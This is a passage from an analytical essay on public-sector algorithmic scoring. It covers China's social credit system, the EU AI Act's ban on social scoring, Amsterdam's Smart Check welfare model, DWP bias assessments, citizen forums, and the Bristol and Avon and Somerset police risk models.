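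The 2019 article is more careful. Dencik and colleagues say the Chinese score is "distinct in many ways" but demonstrates "possible implications of the algorithmic mediation of daily life", and they call it a stark illustration of how consumer scoring had moved into debates about citizenship. They do not claim that Britain was building a Chinese system, but they still describe a score that would combine financial records with social and consumer behaviour to measure a person's overall trustworthiness.

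China did not build that score, and an all-encompassing score was not part of the original plan, according to *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* by MERICS, a Berlin-based China research institute (updated May 2022). In *Untrustworthy*, Jeremy Daum divides the system into three parts: financial credit reports, blacklists of people and firms that have broken the law, and moral education about honesty. Being on one agency's blacklist can lead to penalties from others. A firm that sells tainted food may have trouble getting a licence to trade securities, and someone who refuses to obey a court judgment may be unable to buy a plane ticket.

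The main targets were companies, and much of this was less technological than outsiders imagined. Agencies relied heavily on human investigations and reports, and some sectoral databases passed only 10 to 25 per cent of their blacklist records to the central database.

Some cities did try scoring residents. Brussee reports in *China's social credit score* that Suining deducted points for petitioning the government and Rongcheng for jaywalking. Official media criticised many of these schemes, and by 2019 the central government had made clear that cities could not use scores to punish people. From 2021 Rongcheng's scheme was voluntary and could only give rewards.

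The system could still do serious harm. MERICS reports that officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin, and that some state schools refused places to children whose parents were on the debtors' list. *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) describes social credit as part of a wider model in which the state comprehensively monitors, evaluates and controls its subjects. Daum and MERICS do not deny that China is a surveillance state, but they argue that its more invasive surveillance takes place outside the social credit system.

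The comparison therefore fails to show where British scoring might lead, because China had no system of the kind it assumed. Dencik and colleagues were right, though, that consumer scoring had influenced government. Credit ratings such as FICO in the United States helped inspire China's social credit system, and English councils had used Experian's consumer profiles. Mac Síthigh and Siems make a similar case at greater length in *The Chinese Social Credit System*, treating China's system as part of a worldwide growth in ratings. But they too expected that every citizen might eventually have a score.

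The closest British match to Chinese scoring was Risk Based Verification, which councils used to decide how closely to check Housing Benefit claims. Chinese regulators similarly planned to grade companies from A to D and use the grades to decide how closely to supervise them. In one respect the British systems were worse. A family in Bristol had no way to learn its child's score, whereas China published its blacklists to shame offenders, who could therefore know they were listed and in some cases apply to repair their credit. But Britain had independent courts and a free press, which make abuses easier to expose and challenge.

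Daum warns that when people exaggerate what China does, anything less invasive can seem acceptable. This is a problem for critics of British scoring, because a council can always reply that its system is not like China's.

### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has banned social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. It applies to companies as well as governments, but it does not bind British councils, because Britain has left the EU.

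Even inside the EU, the ban would probably not cover most of the systems in the Cardiff study. A welfare office would likely break it by cutting someone's benefits because of unrelated social media posts, but probably not by using the details of a claim to decide how carefully to check it. The version of Risk Based Verification that added credit agency data is a harder case, because some of the data came from another part of the claimant's life. Bristol's model also mixed data from different settings, but the council used it to offer help, and a court would have to decide whether an unwanted visit from social services counts as bad treatment.

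The Act lets public authorities use AI to assess people's eligibility for benefits, but classes it as "high-risk" and sets requirements such as human oversight. In policing, it separately bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Avon and Somerset's rankings drew on records of actual offences, and officers reviewed the rankings before acting, so a similar system in an EU country would probably be lawful.

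## Technical fixes, citizen participation and the fate of the systems, 2019 to 2026

Interviewees in the Cardiff researchers' 2018 study disagreed about what was wrong with scoring. Managers and developers mostly mentioned technical problems, such as poor data, or colleagues who were slow to adopt the software. Campaigners worried about bias, stigma and families who felt targeted. If the managers were right, a technical fix might be enough. A technical fix tries to remedy the harms of a data system by changing its data, model or documentation, without changing its purpose or who controls it.

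Hintz and his colleagues at Cardiff University favour accurate data, transparency and ethics codes, but do not think these measures go far enough. They argued in 2018 that even a transparent system operates within an unequal relationship between the state and the individual. If a council tells a mother that her rent arrears raised her son's risk score, she still cannot make it withdraw the score, and she may depend on the same council for her home. Unless the law backs ethics codes, the bodies that run the systems decide how far to follow them. The researchers therefore wanted legal restrictions, especially on reusing data for new purposes, and wanted people to be able to refuse a system altogether.

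In *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance*, Hintz (2025) put more weight on what AI is used for. He was responding to four scholars who had proposed institutions such as data cooperatives, in which people jointly manage data about themselves. Hintz thought these could expose and soften harmful uses of AI but would not change the politics behind them. He wrote that governments choose what to look for, "for example, to detect benefits fraud rather than tax evasion". Even a perfectly accurate, unbiased model for finding benefit fraud would examine only people who claim benefits.

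The example is not very good, because Britain's tax authority has used a large data-matching system, Connect, for more than a decade to look for tax evasion. The general point is still sound, because improving a model cannot settle what a government should use it for. But elected governments are supposed to make that choice, and many voters want them to find benefit fraud. Hintz therefore also has to show that the people affected have too little say in it.

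### Amsterdam's fair welfare model

Amsterdam's welfare department went about as far with technical fixes as any public body has. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model for deciding which benefit applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and treat applicants more fairly than its caseworkers did. It consulted experts, tested for bias and gave the model's code to journalists, who described the project in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

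Smart Check used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations which characteristics tended to go with a faulty application, then gave each new application a risk score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

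Whether the original model was biased depended on the measure. It wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants, which seems unfair to the non-Dutch. But 40 per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33 per cent of the non-Dutch, so a flag was less reliable for a Dutch applicant. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, an imperfect model cannot treat them equally by every measure. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because needless investigations do harm.

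To do this, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had needed investigation, and more to cases in which such a person had not. It did the opposite for Western nationalities. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared, but the gap in how reliable the flags were grew, as did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants.

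In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". The project team had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

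This was only one failed attempt at a repair, and it might have succeeded with more time. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the model greatly overestimated how many applications were faulty. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city could easily have corrected this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications.

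The city could not have learned from a longer pilot which measure of fairness to choose, or whether to score applicants at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues for tackling the deeper causes of discrimination instead of adding "some optimization on top".

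The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, which first saw the plan in autumn 2021. The committee persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it asked the city to end the experiment, but the city continued. The committee argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

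Amsterdam is therefore better evidence for Hintz's claim about who decides than for a general limit to what technical fixes can do. Stopping the model did not make the service fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

### The British welfare department's own tests

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar model for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model scores each request, and staff review those that score above a threshold, according to the legal magazine Counsel.

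Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an early internal analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the Department for Work and Pensions had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning. According to the Public Law Project, a legal charity that gave evidence to the committee, the department responded by promising to publish its analyses of bias.

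In the DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), officials considered the statistical results alongside factors including the scale of fraud and delays for claimants to judge whether the model remained "reasonable and proportionate". The department had paid out £0.8 billion in advances over the year and estimated that fraud and error on them came to between £0 and £60 million. The department that ran the model was therefore deciding a political question, namely how much unequal treatment is acceptable to prevent losses of that size.

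The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, visited the department and reviewed classified information, and was satisfied that the model did not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. This is reassuring but does not rule out unequal results, since Amsterdam's first model produced them without using nationality. The public also has to trust the IMA's finding, because it rests partly on classified information. However, pressure from MPs did get the department to publish an assessment, so ordinary parliamentary scrutiny achieved something without any new democratic institution.

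### Giving citizens a say

Hintz's alternative is for the people affected by data systems to help decide whether and how governments use them. One method is the citizens' jury, in which a small group of residents hears evidence on a policy question, deliberates and makes recommendations. In *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022) examined such forums as part of a project from 2019 to 2021. They also studied official consultations, oversight bodies, campaigns, alternative ways of running data systems, and public education about data. The research on forums drew on a workshop, documents from past events and 15 interviews with people in government, civil society and the organisations that run forums (Hintz, 2021, *Towards Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*).

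Britain had already held several citizen forums on data and AI. In 2019, a citizens' jury in Manchester discussed AI in criminal justice, recruitment and healthcare. In 2020, 100 people at a London summit considered the use of health and care data, and a Citizens' Biometrics Council discussed police facial recognition. Hintz and colleagues found that people without expertise could understand these subjects and produce detailed proposals. Some proposals influenced policy, most directly when the forum had a narrow question to answer.

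A narrow question also gives whoever sets it more control. Forums are expensive, so government bodies and think tanks usually commission them. Organisers can steer participants towards accepting a use of data. A jury that has to choose safeguards for facial recognition may never discuss whether the police should have it. Participants rarely gain the power to decide anything. Most forums choose people at random to represent the whole population, which can leave few seats for those a system affects most.

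The evidence that forums work comes partly from people who organise them and so have a reason to think well of them. The 2022 study also found that many public bodies did not consult at all. Councils using Risk Based Verification, the benefit-checking software, had generally not asked the public about it, and almost all thought they did not need to.

Critics can object that participation may make matters worse by giving an unpopular system an appearance of consent. Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how this might happen. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council with "valuable input". The council did improve the design, but a reader might not guess that it had asked the city to abandon the project. Hintz and his colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call "participation-washing", although in 2021 Hintz judged that very few of the British forums were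 only that.

Hintz replies in his commentary that forums are only one of several ways citizens can influence governments. Protest movements, community groups and campaign organisations choose their own questions, and they can change what people consider an acceptable use of data even if they win no vote. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because almost any later change in policy could count as a success. The 2022 study found that campaigners usually acted after a system had caused harm, and that digital-rights groups still worked largely apart from welfare and migrants' groups. Hintz and his colleagues had found much the same division among activists in 2015.

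Participation may also be too slow for a government that wants to act quickly, an objection Hintz's commentary does not address. Amsterdam's experience suggests that it need not be, since the Participation Council took about six months to reach its verdict, while the city spent years building and testing the model. A public body that consults people before it builds a system could save time if they reject it, provided it accepts their answer.

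### The Bristol scores

Residents of Bristol had much less opportunity to object than the recipients in Amsterdam. In 2023 a local group, No More Exclusions, joined other campaigners in calling for the closure of the Think Family Database, the data warehouse behind Bristol's scores. The database stayed open, but in May 2023 the authorities quietly shut down two of the models that used it, one on sexual exploitation and one on criminal exploitation. A freedom of information request revealed the date, as The Bristol Cable reported in *Surveillance isn't safeguarding*.

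A joint investigation by several news organisations revealed more details in 2026. The fullest account is Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*. Wilding works for Liberty Investigates, whose parent charity supports a man preparing a legal case against the police, so the outlet has some stake in the story. But much of the evidence comes from an independent review that Bristol and neighbouring Somerset councils commissioned from the non-profit Social Finance in 2023.

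The reviewers thought the database was useful and said it could lead to "timelier responses" from child-protection staff. They called the risk scores its "weakest element". One employee had complained that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below burglars. Others said girls they knew to be victims of criminal exploitation did not show up. One used to check all 30 names on a list, but this took so long that they "kind of stopped". The council concluded that the models were "not fit for operational use".

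According to the review, the scores had deteriorated after the data changed. Police wanted to use the same model across all five council areas in the region but could not get the other councils to share their records. They then stopped using Bristol's records too, which left the model with only police data. This still covered crimes and their victims but lacked much of the information from schools and social services. The 80 per cent precision that Bristol reported in 2021 may describe an earlier, better version of the model.

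Gary Davies, who led the project, defends it as an honest attempt to protect children. He told Wilding and Burgess that staff never relied on the scores "because they didn't understand it and they didn't value it", and that most of the children with high scores already had a social worker. If he is right, the scores had little effect, good or bad. Debbie Watson, a professor of child welfare who has studied the project since 2022, believes the scores "seriously impacted some young people". The investigation did not trace any child's treatment to a wrong score. Doing so now would be hard, because the reviewers could not find the models' source code, and the council and police appear to have no record of why they stopped using them.

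Bristol City Council declined to be interviewed. In a statement quoted in The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*, councillor Christine Townsend said analytics had "never replaced professional human judgement". She said the council's only remaining predictive model estimates which young people may end up outside education, work and training. The Think Family Database is still in use and holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents.

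### The police models

The police still have a much larger programme, having deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013, according to Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science*. The force also says there that its models only produce a risk score to help officers, and that none assesses the likelihood that someone will commit a crime. This distinction is puzzling because the offender score the Cardiff researchers saw in 2018 was a percentage likelihood of reoffending.

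Wilding and Burgess obtained performance figures for 13 police models and gave them to Eticas, an auditing firm. Eticas concluded that most had low precision. For more than three years, a burglary model was right about fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged. The police replied that they had never deployed this model and that an automated process had kept testing it. The model behind the Offender Management App is a better guide to current practice because the force still uses it. In figures from 2025, it identified only one in three of the people who went on to offend, and one in four of those it flagged did not offend. The force says it updates or turns off models that perform badly and is looking for an independent body to review them.

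### Accuracy and power

A technical critic could have predicted most of these failures, because a model that loses half its data will usually get worse. Hintz and his colleagues would be wary of the obvious remedy, restoring the data, because it means more agencies sharing more information about more families. Making the Bristol scores accurate across the whole region would have required the kind of "golden view" they object to.

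Other disclosures have more to do with power. Government reviewers warned in 2021 that Bristol had used its legal powers to gather sensitive data without building trust among residents, and added that "legality is not the same as legitimacy". The police say that an ethics group reviews each data science project, yet a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met. The explanation was that no model had raised a potential ethical issue, but judging that might be the group's job. This strongly supports the Cardiff argument that public bodies can treat ethics codes as voluntary.

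People also still struggled to find out what data the authorities held on them. John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol and is preparing the legal case, asked the police in early 2024 how they were using his data. They refused to say, and confirmed that he was on the Offender Management App only months later, after he had hired solicitors. In 2025 they told him he had no risk score because they had not linked him to any offence in the past two years.

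Another resident, whom The Bristol Cable calls Naila, tried to find out why police thought her 14-year-old son was at risk of exploitation after a man assaulted him. The council wanted the boy to send a letter of consent from his school email account. She eventually received some information about the assault, but none about how he appeared in the data systems. It is not known whether a score played any part.

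These cases support Hintz's claim that people cannot see or answer what the state concludes about them. They do not show that the systems took power away from citizens, since police kept files on people and refused to disclose them long before they had algorithms. They also count against one part of his argument, because a public body can evidently produce opaque scores without a private company's involvement. Bristol built its own models partly to avoid depending on a supplier's black box, but its staff still could not explain the scores.

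### Current British rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave British public bodies more freedom than they had in 2018 to make significant decisions entirely by machine. An organisation must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. As before, the rules do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so they would probably not have covered Bristol's exploitation models.

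Central government departments are also expected to publish records of algorithms that significantly influence decisions about the public. One of these records, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, names the team responsible and explains that the model assesses requests before payment. The requirement is government policy, not law. When ministers introduced it, they let councils and police forces choose whether to take part, although most of the systems in the 2018 study belonged to those bodies.
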